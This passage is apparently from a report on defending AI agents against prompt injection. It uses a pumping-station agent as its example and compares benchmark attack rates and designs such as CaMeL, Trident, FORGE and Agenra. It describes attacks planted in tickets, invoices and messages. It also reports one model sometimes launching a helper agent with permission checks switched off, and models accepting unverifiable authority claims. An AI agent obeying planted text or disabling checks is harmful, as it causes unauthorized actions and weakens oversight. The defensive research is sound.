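A critic could object that the argument draws too sharp a line between code and text, because attackers also exploit bugs in conventional programs by supplying unexpected input. Hardy's compiler supports this objection. Hardy insists that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra licence. Reviewing the code before that change would not have revealed the danger.

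This weakens the premise that a program can be granted rights because its code was reviewed. Review gives limited assurance, and an organisation has to repeat the review when the program's rights change. The limits of review are also why Anderson's panel wanted a small reference monitor.

But an agent normally works by following the text it receives, so there may be no faulty line of code to repair. When engineers fix a bug in the control program, it stays fixed until somebody changes the code. Developers can train a model to resist a particular planted instruction, but they have to test again whether it will resist a differently worded one. The control program also has no command for filing a work order, so it can't file one at any tank level.

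### Clerks also follow instructions

A second objection is that companies give important rights to people, who also follow instructions in plain language. Fraudsters who pose as executives do persuade accounts clerks to send money, but companies still employ clerks. On this view, following run-time instructions does not by itself make it unsafe to grant rights.

The argument still allows an agent that follows plain language to have the power to act. Clerks also follow instructions in plain language, and companies manage the risk with payment limits, second signatures and calls back to a known telephone number. These controls don't depend on the clerk seeing through every lie, so they are precedents for limits outside the model.

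Clerks also have protections that an agent may lack. A clerk can recognise a colleague's voice or walk down the corridor to ask, whereas a model receives the message and any label about its sender as parts of the same text. Clerks also differ from one another, so a story that fools one may not fool the next, but many organisations run copies of the same model. In an example from Anthropic, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and, if the attack works, compromises every agent that summarises it, without having to choose a particular victim.

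### How well current models resist planted instructions

The models in Uppala's experiment are already old. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model in the line Uppala tested. If models keep improving, their own judgement may be enough protection.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian,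 Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The attacks cover 37 scenarios where success would mean serious harm, such as leaked data or an unwanted payment.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2 percent of cases after 15 attempts, and most others failed in 24 to 53 percent. OpenAI uses its own tests, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks but only 97.13 percent of attacks hidden in outside material, the kind that matters for an agent reading sensor notes. In August, OpenAI had reported that hidden attacks on GPT-5.6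 Sol succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in one pilot a current agent resisted every attack. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as even more resistant, and much less likely than other recent models to act outside its set boundaries.

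#### What a low rate leaves open

These rates depend on the attacks in the test. Opus 5 originally scored 2.0 percent after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September card, its score is 4.8 percent, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and some test conditions changed. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 percent of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With an extra detector that inspects tool results for planted instructions, 2.05 percent succeeded, in 18 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 without the detector, attacks succeeded in only 7 scenarios, so the model with the best score on one test isn't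 necessarily the safest on another. Anthropic points out that real attackers have a harder time because they usually can't practise on the system they want to attack, and repeated attempts may give them away.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.1 percent and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63 percent. In practice, attempts aren't independent. The formula predicts 99 percent for 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, but the measured rate was 63 percent, which suggests that almost all attempts fail in some scenarios, while an early attempt succeeds in others. The station can't tell from an average rate which kind of scenario its agent presents.

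False claims of permission also remain a problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, reports that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, is accepting claims of authorization it can't verify. The commentary also mentions that in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the model launched a helper agent with permission checks switched off. A better model can reduce such cases, but a harness can rule them out by not letting agents switch off the checks.

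A guarantee can also fail, since the proxy or the pump controller may have a flaw. But if the check works and the agent has no right to change pump settings, an attacker gains nothing by rewording a note or leaving a thousand of them. If a defense only has a low failure rate, each extra note gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

For the maintenance agent, better models matter most for the permissions the station can't remove. The agent has to be able to file work orders, so a model that better resists planted text will file fewer false ones. Suppose somebody with a contractor's account leaves 1,000 misleading notes over a year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false order. The station can expect about one false order, which a dispatcher can cancel before a crew sets out. If the agent could also change pump settings, the same rate would mean about one wrong command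 a year, and that command might burst a pipe.

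## When data that was read steers an action

The station can sort its agent's tools correctly and still let an outsider influence the pumps. Suppose a supplier submits a ticket falsely claiming that pump 2 wears out quickly below 1,400 revolutions per minute. The agent reads the ticket, finds the claim plausible and raises the speed. The access matrix lets the agent read tickets and change pump settings, so it allows both calls, but it can't record that one led to the other. Unlike a prompt injection, the ticket changes the agent's behavior through a false claim alone, without an instruction.

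Attackers can easily use monitoring data to influence an agent, because people think of the data as measurements, though log lines and tickets often contain text that outsiders supplied. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that manipulated monitoring data can steer agents that run IT operations. Tests of such agents found that it could lead to harmful repairs, and that cleaning the data according to its structure prevented them.

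Withholding all text from the agent would make it much less useful. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and IT systems. It reports that much of the context for a repair appears only in work orders, manuals and handover notes. It also finds comparatively strong evidence that such agents can read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence on agents that change configurations. An agent that does both needs a rule about which of the data it reads may influence its actions.

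### Secrecy levels and integrity levels

Military researchers first wrote such rules to protect secrets. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, defined a compromise as unauthorized access to information. In the Bell-LaPadula model, every program and every file has a secrecy level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. Without the second rule, a program could read a secret file and copy it into a public one.

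These rules would do little to protect a pump. If the station classed its pump settings as secret, a supplier without clearance couldn't read them but could still change them, because the writing rule allows writing to levels above one's own.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, reverses the rules. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single level can't cover both needs, so Biba added an integrity level, which reflects how much damage an improper change could do.

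| Model | A program may read | A program may change | Information can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bell-LaPadula (secrecy)** | its own level and below | its own level and above | up |
| **Biba, strict version (integrity)** | its own level and above | its own level and below | down |

Under the strict version, an agent with the right to change pumps could never open a supplier's ticket. Biba also described a more flexible rule, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

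new level = min(old level, level of the data)

Suppose the station puts pump settings at level 3, the maintenance schedule at level 2 and the work-order queue at level 1. The agent starts at level 3.

| The agent reads | Level of the data | Agent's new level | What it may still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gauge readings** | 3 | 3 | pump settings, schedule, work orders |
| **A staff member's note** | 2 | 2 | schedule, work orders |
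| **An outside ticket** | 1 | 1 | work orders |

Once the agent has read the ticket, it can't change a pump setting, whatever the ticket said and however the model understood it.

Biba proved that this protection also holds along a chain of programs. Suppose the agent copies the supplier's claim into a note, and a second agent reads the note before adjusting the pumps. The first agent is at level 1, so it can write only to a level 1 note, and the second agent drops to level 1 when it reads the note. A program's level is never higher than that of anything it has read, and no program can write above its own level, so the last item in a chain can't have a higher level than the first.

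But Biba conceded that the rule shows "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can accidentally lose access to something it needs to change, and the only remedy is to restart the program. For an agent, that means a new session without the old text. Biba's third option let programs read anything without losing rights, as long as each program checked its own input. An ordinary access matrix does the same, but at the pumping station a language model would have to check the input.

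Engineers now often use "taint" to mean the mark that untrusted content leaves on data or on a whole session. A harness that taints whole sessions applies Biba's low-water mark policy with two levels.

### Rules about combinations of powers

A simpler approach is to check which powers an agent has in combination. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls one piece of content it reads can get it to read private data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks this attack.

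The Model Context Protocol blog points out that users combine tools from several servers, so this risk depends on the session rather than on any one server. A tool for searching emails, for example, can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. The post quotes a reader's proposal that once a session is tainted, the harness should block any action that could send data out, or require a person's approval. A tool could carry a label that makes the harness mark the session as tainted after using it.

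The trifecta concerns theft, and a false ticket can cause a wrong pump speed without any data leaving the station. The "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025, also covers this case. It names three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. The maintenance agent has all three when it reads tickets and can change pump settings. The station could withhold the tickets, or it could let the agent read them but limit it to writing reports for staff. It could also use two agents, as long as the one that controls the pumps never reads free text from the one that reads the tickets.

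Both rules are easy to check before a session starts, but they are coarse. An agent that reads only trusted gauges and controls pumps satisfies the Rule of Two but can still choose a harmful pump speed by mistake. The rules also forbid many sessions in which no untrusted data would have reached the dangerous call. To allow those sessions, a harness has to track individual values.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

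Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program that calls the tools. The quarantined model reads outside data and extracts values from it, but has no tools. Suppose an engineer asks the station's agent to file a work order for the part named in ticket 417. The privileged model might write:

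```
ticket = read_ticket(417)
part = extract("Which part does this ticket name?", ticket)
file_work_order(pump=2, part=part)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. Here it records that `part` came from an outside ticket. Before each tool call, it checks these origins against a policy. The station's policy might accept a part name from a ticket but reject a pump speed from one. The ticket can change the part name but can't add a tool call, because the program was complete before anyone opened the ticket.

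*Trident* (November 2026), which presents a later design, compares CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4.1, 34.1 percent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against CaMeL. Without attacks, CaMeL completed only 42.3 percent of the tasks, compared with 82.5 percent for the undefended agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the undefended agent resisted every attack and completed 86.8 percent of the attacked tasks, while CaMeL completed 50.8 percent. In these tests, CaMeL gave the newer model no measured protection and lowered its completion rate by 36 points. However, CaMeL also imposes a limit that holds for attacks nobody has tried. The figures come from the developers of a competing system, though they used the policies that CaMeL's developers had written for this benchmark.

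CaMeL does worst when the plan depends on the data. The Trident team built a second benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on the content in 43 of the 45 tasks. CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

Later designs loosen the plan. FIDES lets the planning model choose its next step after each result, but it labels every value for integrity and secrecy and hides untrusted results behind variable names. Progent has a model write the task's access rules and update them as results arrive. This table gives results from the same comparison for GPT-4.1 with attacks present. When a design asked for approval, the researchers always granted it.

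| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No defence** | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| **CaMeL** | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| **FIDES without approvals** | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| **FIDES with approvals** | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| **Progent** | 64.0% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 33.1% |
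| **Trident** | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

Progent's last figure shows a risk of letting rules change at run time. The model that writes its policies reads tool results, so text planted in those results can lead it to permit the attacker's call.

### Labels that no agent can change

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that instead uses fixed labels, which an administrator assigns to every agent, tool and document database in advance. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of which components have passed information to which. Before each call, it checks the path that led to the call against a written policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. Security engineers call this mandatory access control, because neither users nor agents can override the rules.

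One of their examples is a smart home where guests can leave messages and only the owner may open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the door, and the owner later asks the agent to read out the messages. The owner's agent is allowed both to read messages and to open the door, so checking each call separately would not catch the problem. A rule about paths can forbid the agent from using the door tool after it has read a guest's message. The station could likewise forbid the path from an outside ticket to the pump settings. Because the graph spans several agents, the rule would still apply if one agent read the ticket and asked another to change the pump settings. Without the rule, the second agent would become a confused deputy.

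Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded, and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. This result depends on the assumptions that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. Zhang and colleagues found, in tests with vague requests, that agents also overreach for honest users. A path rule prevents this only if the administrator happened to forbid the path involved.

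### Limiting how much outside text can decide

The design in *Trident* lets outside data shape the plan, but only through short answers. It divides the agent among three models:

- the **planner** chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text;
- the **data model** reads untrusted text and has no tools;
- the **policy model** writes the rules for the task from the user's request, the tool definitions and the administrator's own rules.

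A reference monitor written in ordinary code checks every output of all three. The policy model never receives tool results or the planner's requests, since those requests may already reflect the data. This prevents planted text from widening the rules the way it did in Progent.

The paper's main example is a request to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. Who gets paid depends on the email, so nobody can write the exact rule in advance. The administrator instead writes a template that permits a payment of up to $5,000 to an account left blank, and the policy model selects it for one payment. The monitor fills in the account only from the company's record of that vendor. If the email gives new bank details, a payment to that account fails. The invoice amount has no trusted source, so the cap has to limit it.

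#### Counting answers in bits

The planner may send the data model questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. The monitor counts each answer against an influence budget, *β*, as log₂ of the number of possible answers, so a yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit. A second budget, *σ*, covers the information revealed by whether a query or call succeeded, normally 1 bit each time. Longer content stays sealed from the planner, which can put a summary into an email without reading it.

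Suppose the station's planner asks whether a ticket reports a fault, and which of four pumps it concerns, if any. The answers have 2 and 5 possible values, and the query can succeed or fail, so the total charge is log₂(2 × 5 × 2), or about 4.3 bits. The supplier could write a thousand pages and still choose among at most 20 courses of action. In general, with the user's request, the user's decisions and all random choices held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most

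2^(*β* + *σ*)

sequences of visible steps. The developers proved this in Lean for a formal model of the monitor, and checked parts of the monitor's actual code with another tool.

The number of choices doesn't determine how harmful they are, because one bit is enough to select a harmful action that the rules permit. The number also grows quickly in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The team had set the budgets too high to stop anything, so Trident's good results came from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approvals.

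#### What Trident achieved

Trident completed between 54 and 74 percent of attacked ReplanInject runs, depending on the model. If users approved everything, 3.4 to 4.8 percent of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded if users rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but this assumes they never miss one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more runs than Trident (75.2 percent versus 64.4 percent), but its planner had read free text derived from untrusted data in 90 percent of those runs. After that, only the user could stop the text from causing a harmful call.

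With the defence, a run with GPT-4.1 cost about ten cents, roughly eight times as much as without one, and took 34 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for a maintenance question but too long for an emergency stop.

The team deliberately avoided the newest models because those resist the benchmark's attacks on their own. The results therefore show how much protection the design adds to a model that attackers can mislead, but not how much a station with a current model would gain.

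### What relative integrity proves

All these designs let outside data influence an agent to some extent, which makes it hard to define a successful attack. For example, an invoice is supposed to determine a payment, even when an outsider wrote it. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, proposes a definition that compares the real agent with a hypothetical reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan and reads the same kinds of data, but never obeys an instruction in untrusted content. The real agent has relative integrity if everything an attacker can make it do is something that some attacker could also make the reference agent do.

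Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice says.

| The invoice says | Could the reference do the same? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pay Bob** | yes | accepted |
| **Change the payee to Mallory** | yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee | accepted |
| **Also pay Mallory £1,000** | no, it pays only once | rejected |
| **Delete the email afterwards** | no, it deletes nothing | rejected |

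The second verdict is right even though Mallory gets the money. The fault is in the plan, which pays any payee, so an ordinary forged invoice would also have worked. The organisation has to fix the plan, for example by adding a list of known payees.

For the formal definition, let *T*(*r*) be the trusted inputs of a run *r*, in order, and *TE*(*r*) the trusted inputs and effects together, in order. If two runs of the real agent have the same *T* but different *TE*, something other than the trusted inputs changed what happened. The reference must be able to produce both *TE* sequences, though it may read different untrusted content to do so. The order of inputs and effects matters because a payment made after the user cancels differs from one made before, even though the inputs and effects are the same.

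The main result for agents is that an agent has relative integrity if, when it first reads untrusted content, a monitor takes away every tool that planted text could call and gives none back during the session. This holds whatever the plan and however easily the model obeys planted text. Dongol checked the proof in Isabelle, another language for machine-checked proofs. A planted call can come only after an untrusted read, and by then the monitor denies it. A denied call has no effect, so the visible result matches that of a reference agent that never attempted it. This is a proof of Biba's low-water mark for agents.

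Relative integrity is demanding because the condition must hold for every tool. If the station takes away only the pump tool, the pumps are safe, but a ticket can still lead the agent to file a work order that wasn't in its plan. The agent as a whole therefore lacks relative integrity.

Dongol also tested common defences on small model agents, and asked separately whether an attacker could cause new leaks or new actions.

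| Defence | Prevents new leaks? | Prevents new actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Take tools away at the first untrusted read** | yes | yes |
| **Take tools away later** | no | no |
| **Allow only one approved web address** | yes | no |
| **Separate data model, answers unlabelled** | no | yes |
| **Separate data model, answers labelled** | yes | yes |
| **Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it** | no | no |

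The last verdict assumes the worst possible model, so it doesn't show how often a good model would fail. Giving the tools back for the next task also failed if the planted text was still in the model's context, so a tainted agent needs a new session.

The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, and that the plan, the monitor and the user's inputs are trustworthy. A planted instruction can cause only single tool calls, whose results the agent doesn't store. The definition doesn't cover faults in the plan itself, so an agent that always pays Mallory satisfies it. It also doesn't cover whether the agent stays available or how long its actions take, so a station would have to check separately that a correct pump command arrives in time.

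### Taint spreads quickly

Revoking an agent's tools blocks legitimate work as well as attacks. When Dongol's monitor revoked the payment tool as soon as the agent read untrusted data, it blocked both a planted payment and payment of the real bill. A list of known payees let the bill through and stopped payments to strangers, but it did not stop a second payment to someone on the list.

At the station, the agent could lose the pump tool in almost every session. Suppose 5 percent of the records in the sensor history, spread at random, contain a note from an outsider. An agent that reads 50 records will avoid all such notes with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of sessions it loses the tool, usually because of a note that has nothing to do with the pump. If the agent can hardly ever do its job, staff may switch the rule off.

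The best remedy is to separate the data before the agent reads it. One tool could return only numbers and measurement times, and another could return the notes. A session that adjusts pumps would use only the first tool. This works only if outsiders can't influence the numbers, so readings from a supplier's own sensor would still need a low label.

Summaries spread taint as well. Many harnesses replace older text with a summary when a session grows long. If the summary takes the lowest label of anything in it, one outside ticket taints the whole history. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted parts separately, or keeping untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does.

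### When the outside text is the reason to act

Some outside text should lead to action. If a neighbour reports water coming through the station's wall, the right response may be to stop a pump, but an agent that loses access to its pump tool when it reads the report can't do that. *Trident* acknowledges that for an instruction such as "do what Jane's email says", no policy can always distinguish the user's intention from an attacker's. On such tasks, between 13.9 and 27.8 percent of attacks succeeded when users granted every request.

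A trusted person or device then has to confirm the claim. At the station, a pressure gauge might show the drop that a burst pipe would cause, and the station's own controller could stop the pump on that evidence. If no gauge covers that pipe, the duty operator has to check for a burst and then approve that one action. A false report can still waste the operator's time, but it can't stop the pump by itself.

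### Labels can be wrong

Flow rules, like tool hints, depend on accurate labels. Trident assumes that the administrator has labelled every source correctly, just as Biba assumed that integrity levels were assigned correctly.

A label can also fail to reflect indirect influence. Suppose an agent searches its mail for the word "urgent" and looks only at the sender of the first result. The mail server recorded the address correctly, but an outsider who writes "urgent" in a message can determine which address comes up. Trident treats such an address as untrusted until it has counted the choice against the budget. A simpler system that trusts every sender field would not detect the outsider's influence.

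Labels can disappear when an agent saves something to memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory systems and models. In 48, consolidating memories kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how the claim could be used. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions in those tests. Trident goes further and treats anything written by earlier agent tasks as untrusted.

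Even correct labels protect only the agent's own calls, so the supplier's claim can still affect the pump if the duty operator acts on the agent's advice. But the harness can show the operator that the advice is based on an outside ticket, so that the operator knows to check the gauge first.

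## Checks between a proposed action and its execution

A station that wants its agent to help adjust the pumps can't rely on a read-only limit alone. It can still separate observing from acting by letting the agent propose a change and leaving the decision to a person, or to software whose rules a supplier's ticket can't rewrite. This check must be impossible for any call to bypass, as Anderson's panel required, and it also needs a way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

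### Certified procedures and divided duties

Accountants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In an April 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security research had concentrated on military secrets and neglected businesses' need to protect their data from improper changes. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October in response to the paper, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

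In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running a procedure certified to take the data from one valid state to another, such as a transfer that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data. Lampson's matrix could record only that the duty operator may write to the pump settings, whereas a Clark-Wilson list could limit the operator to changing them through the "adjust speed" procedure. The same list could limit the agent to running "propose a speed", which adds an entry to a queue.

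Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to perform different parts of a transaction. When a company buys something, one employee can authorize the order, a second record the delivery, a third record the invoice and a fourth approve the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. If the steps are divided, several people would have to conspire to commit that fraud. The most basic rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it on live data. At the station, the engineer who sets the permitted speeds should therefore not approve a particular change.

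A second agent may be a poor substitute for a second person. If both agents run on the same model and read the same ticket, a false claim that persuades one will probably persuade the other.

Clark and Wilson's model also lets a certified procedure accept raw input, such as what a clerk types, but the procedure must either turn every possible input into valid data or reject it. This rule suits agents well because an agent's proposal is raw input. Biba's rules would keep low-integrity text from ever influencing a pump, whereas Clark and Wilson allow this if a certified procedure has examined the text. Engineers then have to review the procedure, which may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, instead of trying to predict what the agent will do.

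### Human approval and temporary rights

Agents often gain the power to act gradually. In July 2026 Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only requires reading. The job then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds. The team grants more access than it had intended, without redesigning the role or revisiting the decision later.

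Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for fixing things. The agent should normally have a minimal role and receive extra rights only for work that needs them, through a short-lived token, a temporary role or approval of a single action. These rights should end automatically when the work is finished, because temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. High-impact actions, such as deleting or exporting data or changing permissions, should need additional approval.

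A temporary right limits the damage from a stolen credential, but it helps less against planted text. Suppose the agent may change pump 2's speed for ten minutes a day. A thief who tries the token at a random moment has less than a 1 percent chance of finding it valid. But the agent is most likely to read a misleading note planted in pump 2's sensor history while it is working on pump 2, which is also when it holds the right. Approving a single action is safer, because the agent can't use that approval for anything else.

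That protection depends on the approver's attention. The main danger, which security engineers call approval fatigue, is that a person who has confirmed hundreds of harmless requests starts to confirm them without reading. The station can at least avoid asking for approval of reads and show the operator what matters for each change, including the old and new speed, the live tank level and the source of the agent's reason. If the request is only "Allow the agent to use the pump tool?", even an attentive operator has no details to check.

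### Policies that software enforces

Software doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same written rules to every call. Palumbo and colleagues built their monitor, called FORGE, around Datalog, a language from database research in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. Two rules for the station might be:

```
Deny(a) :- PumpChange(a), not OperatorApproved(a).
Deny(a) :- PumpChange(a), TooSoonAfterLast(a).
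```

The first rule denies action *a* if it is a pump change and no operator has approved it. The second denies changes that follow one another too quickly. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others, so a rule can also check whether an outside ticket may have influenced a proposal. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the default the operator has chosen. Evaluating the rules always terminates, and in one test with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

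In a test with a drug-safety system, agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still reached the right answer in every trial, although the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59.

When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason, which can help the agent correct itself and finish its task. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent with FORGE's enforcement, although one of the three did slightly worse.

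Stopping prompt injection had greater drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark the Trident team used to compare its design with CaMeL. They repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Repeated request only** | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| **Plus a model that picks the permitted tools** | 3.1% | 73.4% |
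| **Plus FORGE, rules on where values came from** | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| **Plus FORGE, stricter information-flow rules** | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The low-overhead tool filter prevented most of the attacks. FORGE's rules stopped another 2 percent of them but reduced completed work by 11 points. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for calls that move machinery, but an office assistant might do better with the filter alone.

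FORGE's guarantee holds only for channels it intercepts. A program that opens its own network connection, outside the libraries FORGE monitors, bypasses the rules. The rules can also be wrong, particularly if a language model has translated them from plain English. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement.

#### Permissions that run out

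*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) treats a permission as something an agent can use up. Its policy language can allow one message to one address, or two deletions of one record. Every effect must be allowed by two lists, the user's permissions and the application's, each with its own count. The core that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the developers proved that no count can exceed its limit.

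Agenra can also require a person to approve one exact call. The approval covers the operation, the argument values and the stored results those values came from. If the agent edits or regenerates an approved report, the report needs a new approval, even if the regenerated text is identical. Agenra counts the approval and the quota as used before it runs the tool, and doesn't restore them if the tool fails. This is the cautious choice for a pump, because the pump may have carried out the command even if no reply arrives.

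Widening a permission that has this kind of limit can break a legitimate job and allow a forbidden one. Suppose the agent has two permissions, which Agenra searches in order: one change to pump 2, then one change to pump 1. A job that adjusts pump 1 and then pump 2 succeeds. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either pump, the change to pump 1 uses it up. The remaining permission doesn't cover pump 2, so the job fails halfway. The agent can also now change pump 1 twice, which nobody intended.

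Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker that tests whether a revision would break any old job before the revision takes effect. On 51 revisions they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every old job working and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sent reports from one to two keeps every old job working but also permits a second report.

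The researchers also ran agents that had to deliver a report while planted text asked for the confidential original. Without a guard, an agent based on an open Qwen model sent the original in 15 of 20 attacks, and one based on Hermes sent it once. Agenra stopped all of these leaks, but so did a simple guard the researchers had written by hand for the task. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of 20 deliveries and the Hermes agent 10, with or without a guard. In a separate trial with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, no attack succeeded even against unguarded agents, so the trial couldn't show any security benefit.

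The proofs also don't cover the ordinary Python code that translates the policy, passes each call to the Lean core and then runs the tool. If that code runs a different call from the one it submitted, the core won't detect it. The core can't determine whether a person was right to approve a call, either.

### Auditing writes and letting reads pass

A policy that blocks an attack may also block legitimate work. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how much of this blocked work results from checking read-only calls.

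Before the agent reads any outside data for a task, a model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools. The plan lists the tools the task should need, limits on their arguments and, where necessary, the order in which to call them. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan, which takes about six microseconds. If a user asks who else is coming to a networking event, the plan contains calendar and contact lookups. If text in the event's description then leads the agent to try to send an email, the code blocks the call because the plan has no email tool and, as in CaMeL, planted text can't add one.

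The audit blocks a tool call if the tool isn't in the plan or if the call comes before its turn. If the tool is permitted but an argument breaks a limit, the audit flags the call for review.

Shavit tested this on AgentDojo's logs of GPT-4o from May 2024, which cover 97 tasks and 629 attempts at prompt injection. The results come from 76 of the tasks, after Shavit had used the other 21 for development. Shavit also sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand:

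- 44 are local reads, which look at the user's own mail, files, calendar or accounts and have no outward effect;
- one is an external read, which fetches a web page and can carry data out in the address;
- 24 write something or reach another party.

Auditing every call cut attack success from 45.7 to 3.3 percent, but the audit flagged or blocked at least one call in 40 percent of harmless tasks. Local reads made up 44 percent of the harmless calls it stopped. Shavit then let local reads pass without a check, reasoning that a read planted by an attacker does no harm until the agent writes or sends something.

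In the 3.3 percent figure, an attack counts as stopped only if the audit caught its first malicious call. This is a poor measure for a version that deliberately ignores reads, because an attack may begin with a harmless search. The table is therefore based on whether the audit caught the first malicious call that wasn't a local read.

| What the audit checks | Attacks succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked | Harmless tasks blocked or flagged |
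| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Nothing** | 45.7% | | |
| **Tools, arguments and order** | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| **Tools and arguments** | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| **Tools, arguments and order; local reads pass** | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| **Tools and arguments; local reads pass** | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |

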